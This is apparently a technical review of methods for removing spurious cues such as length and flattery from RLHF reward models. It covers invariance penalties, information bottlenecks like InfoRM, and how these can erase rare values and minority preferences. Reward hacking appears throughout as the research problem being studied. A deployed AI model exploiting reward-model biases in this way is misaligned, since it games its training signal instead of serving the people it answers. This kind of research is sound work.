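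*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) applies invariance to the reward model. Its method, DIAL, uses labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled data from another. In one test, the model had to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of them from the same category. All the labelled examples used a single majority category, such as fruit, so the rule "choose whatever isn't fruit" worked perfectly on them. A reward model trained only on those labels often did no better than chance (20%) on other categories. DIAL learned the intended rule without any labels from the new category.

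So a second environment can be useful even when nobody has labelled it. But a method that gets its invariance by making the features follow the same distribution in both environments can remove relevant features. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a relevant feature may be more common in one environment than in another. Warnings about drug interactions, for instance, will be more common in a medical dataset than in a collection of cooking questions, and that is no reason to remove them.

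### Why one pooled dataset is not enough

Many preference datasets don't record the information that would define environments. *BA-DPO* (2026), which corrects for the biases of individual annotators, notes that the data used for earlier corrections didn't include annotator identities. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that environments can't be recovered from the comparisons themselves without further assumptions.

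Their counterexample uses two yes-or-no features, which can stand here for whether the first answer is more detailed and whether it is longer. In one possible world, detail drives the annotators' choices and agrees with them 75% of the time. Length agrees with the choice 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In a second possible world, length drives the choices and agrees with them 85% of the time throughout, while detail agrees 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Pooling the halves gives these proportions in both worlds:

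| Features that agree with the choice | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Detail and length | 63.75% |
| Length only | 21.25% |
| Detail only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

A method that uses only the pooled comparisons must learn the same thing in both worlds, and a model that relies on either feature goes wrong in at least one of them. This is true of any training loss, including one with an information penalty. If IRM is given the two halves separately, it can identify detail as the stable feature in the first world and length in the second. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for any such pooled dataset, a different division into stable and spurious features could have produced the same data.

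They confirmed this with images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the standard version, the digit's shape determines the label (with some noise) and colour is the unstable feature. They built a second version with the roles reversed. In both test sets, the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. EIIL infers environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model.

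| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, environments inferred | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, environments given | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the stable feature only | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL works if the ordinary model relies mainly on the spurious feature. In both versions, the ordinary model relies mainly on colour because colour predicts the training labels better. EIIL's assumption therefore holds in the first version, where colour is spurious, but fails in the second, where EIIL discards colour even though it should keep it.

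Lin and colleagues use extra information about each example, such as its date or location, to divide the data. Their method learns the division that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible, then trains the model to keep the penalty small. In preference data, this information could include annotator identities, collection dates and prompt sources, provided that the cue's influence varies with them. Dividing the data at random wouldn't help, since both parts would follow the same distribution.

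### Naming the cue

If developers already suspect length, they can target it directly. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give an exact definition of success. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else left alone. For length, this means that an answer would get the same score if it had been longer or shorter with nothing else changed.

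Ordinary data doesn't contain such pairs, so Veitch and colleagues derive testable consequences, which depend on why the attribute Z and the label are associated. If the text influences the label and a common cause links the label to Z, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z. If instead the label influences the text, the output must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. This second condition also applies when the association comes only from how examples were selected for the dataset, as long as it is purely spurious. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or discard useful information. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

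Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, bring this approach to reward models. They note how hard it would be to turn a 100-word response into a genuine 50-word counterpart, and they enforce independence instead. Their method sorts answers into length bins and penalises any difference between the bins' score distributions. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

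MMD(P, Q) = sup_u (E_P[u(s)] − E_Q[u(s)])²,

where s is the score and u ranges over a large family of functions. With only u(s) = s, this would be the squared difference between the average scores. The larger family also picks up differences in spread and shape. The training loss is

Bradley–Terry loss + λ·Σ_{m,m′} MMD(P_m, P_m′),

with the sum running over pairs of bins. The same penalty works for flattery or any other attribute that developers can label.

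Good answers may be more common in some bins than in others. Suppose detailed answers deserve 1 point and sparse ones 0, and that 80% of long answers are detailed but only 20% of short ones. The ideal reward model ignores length, yet its scores average 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, so it incurs an MMD penalty. If the score can depend only on detail and length, the distributions match exactly only if the model gives every answer the same score, or if it scores long detailed answers the same as short sparse ones and long sparse answers the same as short detailed ones. The second option rewards detail in one bin and punishes it in the other. A moderate λ produces a compromise that still sacrifices real quality.

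This seems to contradict Veitch and colleagues' result, since the ideal model is invariant to length but fails the independence test. The apparent contradiction arises because Wang and colleagues' causal diagram assumes that the part of an answer unaffected by length is also statistically unrelated to length. But detail makes answers longer, so the assumption fails in the standard case. Fein and colleagues choose a better target by requiring that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed. They also cite earlier findings that length bias is more than a simple spurious correlation and that corrections for it often go too far.

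Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version, which matches the bins separately among chosen and rejected answers. This should do less damage, because chosen answers of different lengths are probably closer in quality than answers in general. The results don't show which version is better. In a test built from Yelp reviews, the conditional version reduced the planted bias the most and greatly improved accuracy. In a test built from film reviews, it again reduced the bias the most, but its accuracy on reviews without the planted concept was 61%, compared with about 74% for a standard reward model and 88% for the unconditional version.

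Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem when they re-examined a published correction that estimates the effect of length on the score and removes it. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Reinforcement learning, however, compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation among those answers is the one that matters there. After the correction, all four of the newer models tended to give shorter answers to the same prompt higher scores, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than before.

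### Penalising only information about the cue

Li and colleagues' method, DIR, keeps the language of information theory but changes what it penalises. It maximises

I(P; X) − λ·I(P; b),

where P is the reward model's predicted preference, X the prompt with its two answers, and b the named cue. For length, b records whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Unlike InfoRM, DIR charges only for what reveals b. A feature that seldom matters therefore costs nothing under DIR, unless it also says something about length.

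Maximising the first term comes down to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, Li and colleagues use the difference H between the representations of the two answers. The predicted preference cannot contain more information about b than the representations do, so it is enough to limit I(H;b). They estimate that with a contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB):

average of log q(b_i | H_i) − average of log q(b_j | H_i),

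where q is a small classifier that guesses b from H. The first average uses the correct value of the cue for each pair of answers, and the second uses values from all the pairs in the batch. If q can only guess, the two are equal and the penalty is zero. If q always gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 and the two values are equally common, the penalty is 1.10 nats. The true information in that case is 0.37 nats, so the bound can be quite loose.

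Training alternates between two updates. The classifier first learns to recover the cue from the current representations. The reward model then learns to make the cue harder to recover from them, while still fitting the preference labels. The guarantee depends on the classifier, because CLUB is an accurate upper bound only if q is close to the true relationship. If a two-layer classifier misses length information that the reward model stores in a more complicated form, the estimated penalty will be low and the information will stay in the representations.

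Li and colleagues criticise the MMD penalty for forcing together the scores of answers that differ in substance, but DIR has a milder form of the same problem. In the earlier example, annotators choose the more detailed answer 80% of the time, and that answer is the longer one 85% of the time. A representation that records only which answer is more detailed still carries 0.27 nats of information about length, and it lowers the preference loss by 0.19. Even with an exact measure of information, if λ is above about 0.7, blurring detail gives a lower total loss than recording it faithfully. A smaller λ leaves some of the cue in place. In Li and colleagues' test, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, although some of what remained may reflect real quality.

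Naming a cue also does nothing about unnamed cues. *BA-DPO* requires the user to declare an attribute, then estimates how strongly each annotator favours it. In its experiments, correcting for length left the bias on a second attribute in place. Correcting for one cue may even make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty, for example, made a language model more confident and less accurate. They suggest, plausibly, that the penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models tend to favour the confident answers that result.

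Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal a shift from one cue to another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a clean removal, a shift to another cue and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the tester knows the true reward. To tell them apart, a tester must tune a language model with and without the correction, then measure its true quality and the other cues. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports all of these results. Their remedy needs a list of cues to track, so it can only rule out a shift to cues on that list.

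### Separating the cues without naming them

Yang and colleagues share the worry that developers cannot anticipate every cue. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's final hidden state h into two noisy codes. A "causal" code z_c is supposed to hold what matters to preference, and a "non-causal" code z_nc is supposed to hold the rest, such as length. The score depends only on z_c. The loss has five parts:

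L_pref + λ₁·KL(z_c) + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·KL(z_nc) − λ₄·L_adv.

The first two parts make up InfoRM's loss, applied to z_c. L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from the two codes together, and penalizing it stops the model from discarding information. The fourth part limits the size of z_nc. L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a second small network that tries to predict the preference label from z_nc. The adversary learns to make L_adv small, while the encoder receives the same gradient with its sign reversed and so learns to make L_adv large. If this works, z_nc contains nothing that predicts the label.

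That constraint acts on the wrong code to remove a predictive cue. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time, whatever its content. If z_nc contains length, the adversary can use it to predict their choices, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from z_nc. The reconstruction term still rewards keeping length somewhere, and the only other place is z_c. There, length lowers the preference loss, and only the same general information penalty as in InfoRM opposes it. The adversary thus tends to push an unnamed but predictive cue into z_c, the code that determines the score.

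The design makes more sense for features that don't predict the label, because storing them in z_nc can make z_c smaller. Yang and colleagues do report that CausalRM's scores depend less on length and flattery. The extra terms also change the underlying language model, so they may help in ways that are hard to infer from the loss. But the loss doesn't guarantee that z_c contains only causes of preference, despite its name.

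Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) offer a guarantee in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden factors Z underlie each prompt and answer, and ask when one can recover the good factors, Z_C, up to an invertible transformation. Such a transformation may mix the good factors with one another, but it loses none of them and adds no spurious ones.

Their first theorem covers a named cue S. It requires that the text determine the hidden factors and that the distribution of the spurious factors change enough with S. Specifically, for any set of factor values that has nonzero probability and can't be defined by the good factors alone, some two values of S must give the set different probabilities. Two values of S, such as "long" and "short", can be enough. But the theorem defines the good factors as those independent of S. If S is length, detail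 counts as spurious because it varies with length, and the guarantee covers its removal.

The second theorem needs no named cue, but it does need several human labelers. Labeler k has a reward

R_k = W_k·Z_{A_k} + ε_k,

where A_k is the subset of factors that this labeler uses, W_k contains the weights and ε_k is independent noise. The reward must be linear in the factors, and there are four further assumptions, with n for the number of factors:

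- **Identifiable rewards.** Two different parameter values never give the same distribution of R_k. This holds for a Gaussian, for example.
- **Varied answers.** The possible values of Z include n linearly independent points.
- **Varied labelers.** The possible weight vectors include n linearly independent ones.
- **No fixed relation between weights.** For every subset A that a labeler may use, and every nonzero vector v with one entry per factor in A, the weights on A satisfy W_A·v = 0 with probability zero.

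Under these assumptions, the factors that all the labelers share can be recovered with probability one. If one labeler uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. To conclude that the shared factors are the good ones, Ng and colleagues also require that every labeler's reward depend on every good factor and that no spurious factor influence all the labelers.

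Length probably violates the last condition. If every annotator is at least slightly swayed by it, length is a shared factor, and the theorem counts it as good. Ng and colleagues accept this, noting that a spurious factor everyone uses would be indistinguishable from a real one. The requirement that everybody use every good factor is just as demanding. A single annotator who knows nothing about drug interactions won't reward a warning about them, which is enough to exclude the warning from the shared set. A value that only some people hold is excluded too. But a factor stays in the set if annotators disagree only about its direction, since someone who dislikes sympathetic openings still responds to sympathy.

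The theorem concerns each labeler's numerical rewards, but ordinary preference data shows only which answer won each comparison, and many datasets don't record who chose it. Ng and colleagues describe a practical method but test it only where the developers have named the cue.

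## The case that the penalty discards rare values

In the earlier example of a rare value, nearly every annotator chooses the answer that warns against combining two medicines, but only one prompt in five hundred calls for the warning. An information penalty may remove this preference from the reward model, because the model needs extra information to recognise these prompts and that information very rarely improves its predictions. Whether this happens depends mainly on the penalty weight, β, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of the value above which the preference is lost.

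### A break-even price

The assumptions in this illustrative calculation don't describe any actual dataset. A value applies in a share p of comparisons. When it applies, it determines the label, favouring each of the two answers half the time. When it doesn't apply, it carries no information about the label. It is also independent of every other feature.

Without the value, the label is a coin toss with 1 bit of uncertainty. Encoding the value removes that bit in a share p of comparisons, so it saves p bits on average. To do so, the representation must record whether the value applies, which takes H(p) bits, and which answer it favours when it does, which takes another p bits on average. The value is therefore worth keeping only if

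p > β·[H(p) + p], or equivalently β < p / (H(p) + p).

The last column of the table assumes that annotators choose the wrong answer one time in ten when the value applies. The saving is then only 0.53p, but the information needed is the same.

| Share of comparisons, p | Bits saved | Bits needed | Break-even β | Break-even β with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.569 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
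| 1% | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Miao and colleagues chose a penalty weight of β = 0.1 for InfoRM. With error-free labels, a value would have to apply in at least about one in 190 comparisons to be kept at that weight. A value that applies in 1% of comparisons would be kept, but the drug warning, which applies in 0.2%, would be dropped. If 10% of the labels were wrong, even a value that applies in 10% of comparisons would fall slightly below the threshold.

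Most of the penalty comes from recognising the situation. At p = 1%, recognition takes 0.081 bits and the verdict only 0.010. InfoRM's starting objective, which doesn't penalise information about the label, would therefore help very little, raising the break-even β from 0.11 to 0.12.

The break-even β falls slowly as values get rarer, so the worry applies only to fairly heavy penalties. At β = 0.01, one of the lower weights that Miao and colleagues tried, dropping a value would improve the training objective only if the value were so rare that no dataset would contain it. But in their later experiments, reward hacking returned at weights below 0.1. The weight that suppressed hacking is thus close to the weight at which dropping rare values starts to improve the objective.

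Experiments in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) support the general idea of a threshold. As the weight varied, image classifiers' accuracy and the amount of information they kept changed in jumps. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) analyses the extreme case, in which a badly chosen weight makes it optimal to ignore the input. The weight at which this happens depends on the largest "confident, typical, and imbalanced" subset of the examples, which roughly means a large group with predictable labels. Drug warnings have predictable labels but form a tiny group, so they would do little to keep a model from ignoring the input.

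### What the calculation leaves out

A representation can also encode a value partially, by flagging a random subset of the comparisons in which it applies. Suppose the value applies in a fraction p of comparisons. If the representation flags very few of them, each flag reduces the prediction loss by one bit and adds log₂(2/p) bits of information, because it places the comparison in a class that makes up p/2 of the data. The value is then worth encoding at least partially for β up to 0.23 at p = 10%, 0.13 at 1% and 0.09 at 0.1%. At β = 0.1, the best scheme of this kind flags 98% of the relevant cases for a value that applies in 10% of comparisons, 81% for one that applies in 1%, and about 2% for the drug warning.

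InfoRM also applies its penalty to each answer in a pair separately. This makes almost no difference if the representation marks only the answers that omit a needed warning, but if it also marks the answers that include one, the penalty doubles and the break-even β halves.

InfoRM's fixed Gaussian gives a similar limit. Suppose the representations of ordinary answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which adds no penalty, while those of answers that omit a needed warning have mean μ and the same standard deviation, which adds μ²/2 nats per answer. Predicting a label with certainty reduces the loss by at most 0.69 nats, so at β = 0.1 the weighted penalty exceeds any possible reduction once μ passes about 3.7. Because only one answer in a thousand omits a needed warning, a representation drawn at 3.7 is about as likely to come from an ordinary answer, moved there by noise, as from an answer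 that omits a warning.

The network could reduce the noise instead, but that would increase the penalty for every answer. At β = 0.1, halving the spread for all answers would add 0.064 nats per comparison to the loss, about 46 times the most that the drug warning can lower it on average.

The most important assumption is that the value shares nothing with other features. If the representation already records, for some other reason, that a prompt is about dangerous medicines, then the warning adds only p bits to the information being penalized, and is worth keeping at any β below 1.

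The representation can also merge a rare value into a common one. Suppose some common feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, and the representation uses one bit to record which answer has it. On drug prompts, the encoder could use the same bit to record which answer has the warning, without increasing the penalty. The model would then give the answer with the warning a 75% chance of being chosen, which keeps nearly three-fifths of the possible reduction in prediction loss.

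The warning then still affects the score, but only as much as the common feature does, because the two are merged and both give a lead of about 1.1 points. A flattering tone worth two points could then outweigh a warning that nearly every annotator treats as decisive. Merging the two lowers the loss, though the network still has to learn to do so from a small number of examples. The calculation therefore gives more support to the claim that the penalty reduces the weight of rare values than to the claim that it deletes them.

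### Rare cues have the same price

Suppose that one prompt in five hundred asks for a quotation, and that annotators always choose the answer that credits somebody famous, whether or not the attribution is right. This cue is spurious, but p is the same as for the drug warning and the labels are just as predictable, so every number in the calculation is the same. If both features stand alone in the representation, no penalty weight keeps the warning and drops the famous name, though merging with other features can preserve either one.

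In the strongest length preference that Singhal and colleagues measured, the longer answer won 63.1% of the time. By the earlier squared-correlation rule, this length bias has a break-even β of 0.07, compared with 0.08 for an error-free value that applies in one comparison in a thousand. In principle, a β between the two could remove the common cue and keep the rare value. But if the longer answer won 75% of the time, length would have a break-even β of 0.25 and would survive a larger penalty than even a value that applies in a tenth of comparisons.

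The penalty therefore ranks features by how much they improve prediction per bit, regardless of the stakes. A missed drug warning adds no more to the loss than misranking two birthday greetings.

The usual ways of choosing β can also miss the loss of a rare value. If a reward model drops the drug warning and guesses on those prompts, its overall accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. Miao and colleagues chose β using average win rates and outliers among the tuned model's answers, and a loss this small could easily go unnoticed in both.

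### Minority preferences disappear in the averaging

Minority preferences are a separate problem, because the reward model can lose them without any compression. As in the earlier nine-to-one example, pooled labels look the same whether a minority disagrees or makes mistakes. If a quarter of annotators dislike sympathetic openings and the input doesn't identify the annotator, the model fits the data best by scoring the sympathetic answer ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher. It would do the same if everyone liked sympathetic openings and a quarter of the labels were random mistakes. The representation is computed from the input, so it can't identify the annotator either, and setting β to zero wouldn't recover the minority's view.

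Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) state in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that, without annotator identities, we can observe only the share of people who prefer each answer, and infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same shares. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the majority's preference. With a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, a reward lead of 1.1 points multiplies the odds of the sympathetic answer by about 59,000, so a three-to-one split among people becomes near-unanimity in the language model's answers.

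*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also places the loss at the step where developers combine the judgements, before any optimisation. Its example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Either year can be a reasonable answer, but a single reward target may keep one and suppress the other. The paper calls this "Preference-Validity Compression", a term that refers to combining judgements, not to an information penalty.

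A bloc of dissenters looks different from a set of random flips across many kinds of pair. People who dislike sympathy may agree with everyone else about arithmetic, whereas random flips affect both topics equally. A reward model can therefore learn that people disagree about sympathy but not about arithmetic. It still can't learn who is on which side, and an information penalty may obscure even the disagreement, since recording which topics are contested takes information.

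If developers add the annotator's identity to the input, the model can learn the minority preference. When a quarter of annotators dissent on every comparison, recording whether an annotator belongs to that group takes 0.81 bits and removes 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label. Even if the penalty counts this information twice, once for each answer, keeping it lowers the training loss at any β below 0.5. Compression therefore poses little threat to a minority that the model can identify and that disagrees often. If a group disagrees only on rare topics, its preferences are penalized as heavily as any other rare value.

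In the InfoRM simulation, Miao and colleagues represented disagreement with random label flips and measured success by the original gold model's score. By that standard, a reward model should ignore the flipped labels, and InfoRM's stability counts in its favour. But if the same labels had come from a quarter of the population with a different preference, ignoring them would have meant serving only the other three-quarters. The simulation couldn't have detected this harm because it has no second gold model to represent the dissenters.

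The experiments with human comparisons have a similar limitation. GPT-4 judged the answers under instructions to produce "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". A language model that served the majority better and a minority worse would have scored well.

### Unusual answers and local values

Rare values are also at risk during reinforcement learning if developers add IBL, Miao and colleagues' penalty on answers whose representations are outliers. A rare value lies in a direction where the preference data vary little, and the theoretical argument for IBL is that the reward model's score is least reliable in such directions.

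Suppose a yes-or-no feature appears in a share q of the original answers and has its own dimension in the representation. Without noise, an answer with the feature lies √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from the mean in that dimension. This distance is 1 if the feature appears in half of the answers, about 10 if it appears in one in a hundred, and about 32 if it appears in one in a thousand. In a 128-dimensional representation with IBL's recommended weight of 0.1, the one-in-a-thousand feature would lower an answer's reward by about 2.2 points. Noise in the representation could shrink this reduction to less than 0.1 points.

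The effect also depends on whether the feature marks warnings or answers that dangerously omit them. In the first case, IBL discourages correct warnings because warnings are unusual, while in the second it discourages the omission and so protects the value.

A result from Halpern and colleagues suggests that removing outliers can be fairly harmless, though each outlier in their work is a whole viewpoint. They replace the single reward model with a weighted set of reward functions, chosen so that the share of functions that score an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. Suppose the match is perfect, and developers then remove every function that disagrees with the population more than 11 times as often as the best single function does. By their theorem, the removed functions have at most a tenth of the total weight, and the typical error in the shares afterwards is at most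 10 percentage points. Someone who differs from the majority only about drug interactions would not count as an outlier. But the guarantee would still hold if the removal eliminated the views of a tenth of the population.

The rival approach, comparing environments, can threaten local values more directly than an information penalty does. Suppose ten countries supply equal numbers of comparisons. Annotators in one country choose the more respectful form of address 90% of the time, and those in the other nine have no preference. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives respectful address a small lead of 0.16 points. Strict invariance keeps only features whose best weight is the same in every country. The best weight for respectful address is 2.2 in one country and zero in the others, so strict invariance treats it as spurious and gives it no lead. The labels would look the same if a labelling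 firm in that country had trained its staff to favour respectful address against their own preferences, so strict invariance would discard the preference in both cases.

The conflict can also exist within a country. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth about Bumiputera privileges, which favour Malays and other indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported them, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents favoured equal treatment. If preference labels followed these figures, a reward model trained on the pooled data would score the two positions almost equally. An invariance penalty across the two groups would remove support for the privileges as a feature, because its effect on the reward reverses between them.

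Recording the context in the input can solve this. The feature "respectful address when the user is from that country" may predict the label equally well wherever it applies, so requiring invariance no longer rules it out. But the feature is then a rare value, and an information penalty penalises the reward model for recognising when it applies.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does the reverse of enforcing invariance. It runs a general reward model on one country's comparisons, discards those where the model's prediction matches the local label, and trains a local reward model on a weighted set of the rest. The filter increases the share of comparisons that reflect the country's distinctive preferences, but it also increases the share that are mislabeled. Suppose the general model is right about everything except real local differences, which affect 10%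 of comparisons, and 10% of labels are errors spread evenly. Half of the remaining comparisons would then be mislabeled.

### Mistakes can look like rare values

Annotators do make mistakes, and a model that fits every rare pattern will fit those too. If a feature appears in only ten comparisons and has no bearing on the labels, the chance that it appears to decide all ten in the same direction is one in 512. If a large network could detect a million such features, about 2,000 would look like perfectly reliable values. The InfoRM simulation shows that limiting what a model fits can help, since the flipped labels harmed the standard reward model much more than InfoRM. Chua and colleagues also accept that pooling judgements is reasonable when disagreement comes from noise or error.

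This is a good reason to distrust patterns with few examples, but the information penalty depends on a pattern's share of the data. The InfoRM simulation used 20,000 comparisons, so a value that applies once in a thousand would have 20 examples. In 10 million comparisons it would have 10,000, too many to be a coincidence, yet the break-even β is 0.08 in both cases. A developer who kept β at 0.1 while collecting more data would still discard the value long after the risk of fitting mistakes had passed.

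Developers could lower β as the data grow, at the risk of more reward hacking, or they could give rare cases more weight. In image recognition, *Mixture of Balanced Information Bottlenecks for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) combines a bottleneck with rebalancing and reports better results on rare classes without harm to common ones. In the calculation above, counting each drug-interaction prompt ten times would raise the break-even β from 0.09 to 0.12, enough to keep the warning at β = 0.1. But images in such datasets have class labels that identify the rare cases, and a preference label doesn't record which value decided it. Developers would have to list the rare values themselves, and avoiding the need for a list was the main attraction of an information penalty.

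## Whether keeping less information causes better generalization

Losing some rare values might be acceptable if compression reliably made reward models more accurate on answers they had not seen. Miao and colleagues expect it to, because they think discarding irrelevant detail helps prevent overfitting. The broader idea that networks generalize well because they keep little information about their inputs is older than InfoRM. Researchers have debated it since 2017, mostly using small networks and simple tasks.

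### Fitting first, then compressing

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed that neural networks compress their inputs even without an information penalty. They trained small networks on an artificial task with 12 yes-or-no inputs (4,096 possible patterns) and one yes-or-no label. Throughout training, they estimated how much information each layer held about the input and about the label.

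The results are averages over 50 networks, each trained on 85% of the patterns. During the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they lost information about the input, while their information about the label mostly kept rising.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Once the training error is low, the adjustments from different batches mostly cancel out, and the weights drift almost at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this drift removes details that the labels don't depend on, and believed this compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

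When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, about 200, however, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they blamed compression for most of the resulting overfitting. So even on their account, compression helps only if there is enough data to show which details matter. A reward model trained on 20 examples of a rare value may not have enough data about that value, even if it has many comparisons in total.

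### Networks that generalize without compressing

Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and reproduced both phases. They then replaced the activation function, which converts the weighted sum of a unit's inputs into its output. The original function, tanh, levels off at −1 and 1. The replacement, the widely used ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training and the compression phase disappeared. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different way of estimating information.

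They also found every combination of compression and generalization. The linear networks in the table have no activation function, so their generalization error can be calculated exactly.

| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network on the original task | Tanh network trained on 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; linear network | Linear network in conditions that favour overfitting |

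Random drift did not explain the compression either. When Saxe and colleagues computed each adjustment from the whole dataset, which removes the randomness, the tanh networks compressed just as before.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of misleading cues, they gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 were pure noise. The network's information about the noise inputs rose and then fell, but its total information about the input did not fall. A network can therefore discard useless features while keeping more information overall, so the total, which InfoRM penalizes, doesn't reliably show whether a particular feature has been discarded. The noise inputs were also easier to discard than a typical spurious cue because they didn't predict the target. Ordinary training would treat length more like one of the 30 useful inputs, since length predicts preference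 labels.

These experiments are evidence against the claim that ordinary training compresses information and that this compression causes generalization. Saxe and colleagues left open whether an explicit penalty could help in a network with built-in noise, and InfoRM has both.

### What the measurements were tracking

In an ordinary network, the mutual information between input and representation is either infinite or constant. With continuous inputs and tanh units it is infinite, because the representation can encode the input in arbitrarily fine differences. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment used only 4,096 equally likely input patterns, and each almost always gets its own representation, so the mutual information stays at 12 bits throughout training. The decline they plotted therefore can't have been a decline in the true mutual information.

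The information was measured by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 bins and treating outputs in the same bin as identical. When a tanh unit has moderate weights, its outputs spread over many bins. As the weights grow, nearly all the outputs move into the two end bins, and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit's positive outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading out as the weights grow.

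How much information a network appears to keep also depends on how the researcher measures it. Suppose one linear network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again, while another multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. They always give the same output. But if the input is a standard Gaussian and a researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the middle value to get a finite measurement, the first network appears to keep 0.5 bits and the second 3.3. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of such networks, which must generalize equally well because they compute the same function.

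Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by building Gaussian noise into the network. Their simplest example is a single tanh unit with four possible inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 has the positive label. Training first moves the four outputs apart, and if the inputs are equally likely, the information approaches 2 bits. Later, the three outputs that share a label move together until the noise makes them almost indistinguishable, and the information falls towards 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label. Compression here is the clustering of inputs that share a label, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the earlier binned measurements had also been measuring clustering.

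Compression can be real when a network contains noise. Goldfeld and colleagues built a compressing network with a variant of ReLU that never levels off, although Saxe and colleagues had claimed that networks with such functions don't compress. But they found no simple link to generalization either. A noisy version of the original tanh network compressed and reached 97% accuracy on test data. When they constrained the weights so that the units rarely reached their limits, compression almost vanished and accuracy was 98%. The test loss also rose late in training in the compressing network, but not in the other. The difference in accuracy is small and the task is artificial, but if compression caused generalization, one would expect the compressing network to do better.

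Later work has mostly supported the critics. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a 2021 review by Geiger, which concluded that networks probably do not compress, and a study by Lorenzen and colleagues that found compression consistently only in the output layer. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, points to invertible networks, whose input can be recovered exactly from any layer. These networks can't compress, yet they matched the best networks of the time on standard benchmarks.

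The objection about infinite information doesn't apply to InfoRM, because its encoder adds noise to the representation and the score depends on the noisy value. If a developer removed the noise after training and scored answers from the means, the objection would apply, since even a tiny difference between two means would distinguish the answers perfectly.

The noise makes it harder to tell whether compression caused an improvement. When Goldfeld and colleagues trained a digit classifier with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, the average number of errors fell from 50 to 39 without any information penalty. Small amounts of Gaussian noise made no difference, and the largest amount raised the errors to about 2,200. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) also recounts Amjad and Geiger's argument that earlier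 gains from bottleneck training came from the approximations that made it practical. Those approximations favour simple and robust representations, which may help whether or not the mutual information falls. InfoRM uses the same kind of approximation.

### A bound that shrinks with the information kept

A model's generalization gap is its average loss on new examples minus its average loss on the training examples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed that a small representation doesn't guarantee a small gap. In their counterexample, the encoder memorizes the training data and represents each training example by its label.

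A reward model could do the same by storing one bit for each training answer to record whether the annotator chose it. The model would then fit every training comparison perfectly, but the bits it gave to new answers could be arbitrary. InfoRM's penalty wouldn't prevent this, because at β = 0.1, storing one bit for each of the two answers in a comparison adds 0.2 bits to the loss and reduces the prediction loss by one bit. Training usually makes only one pass through the comparisons, which does more to prevent such memorization.

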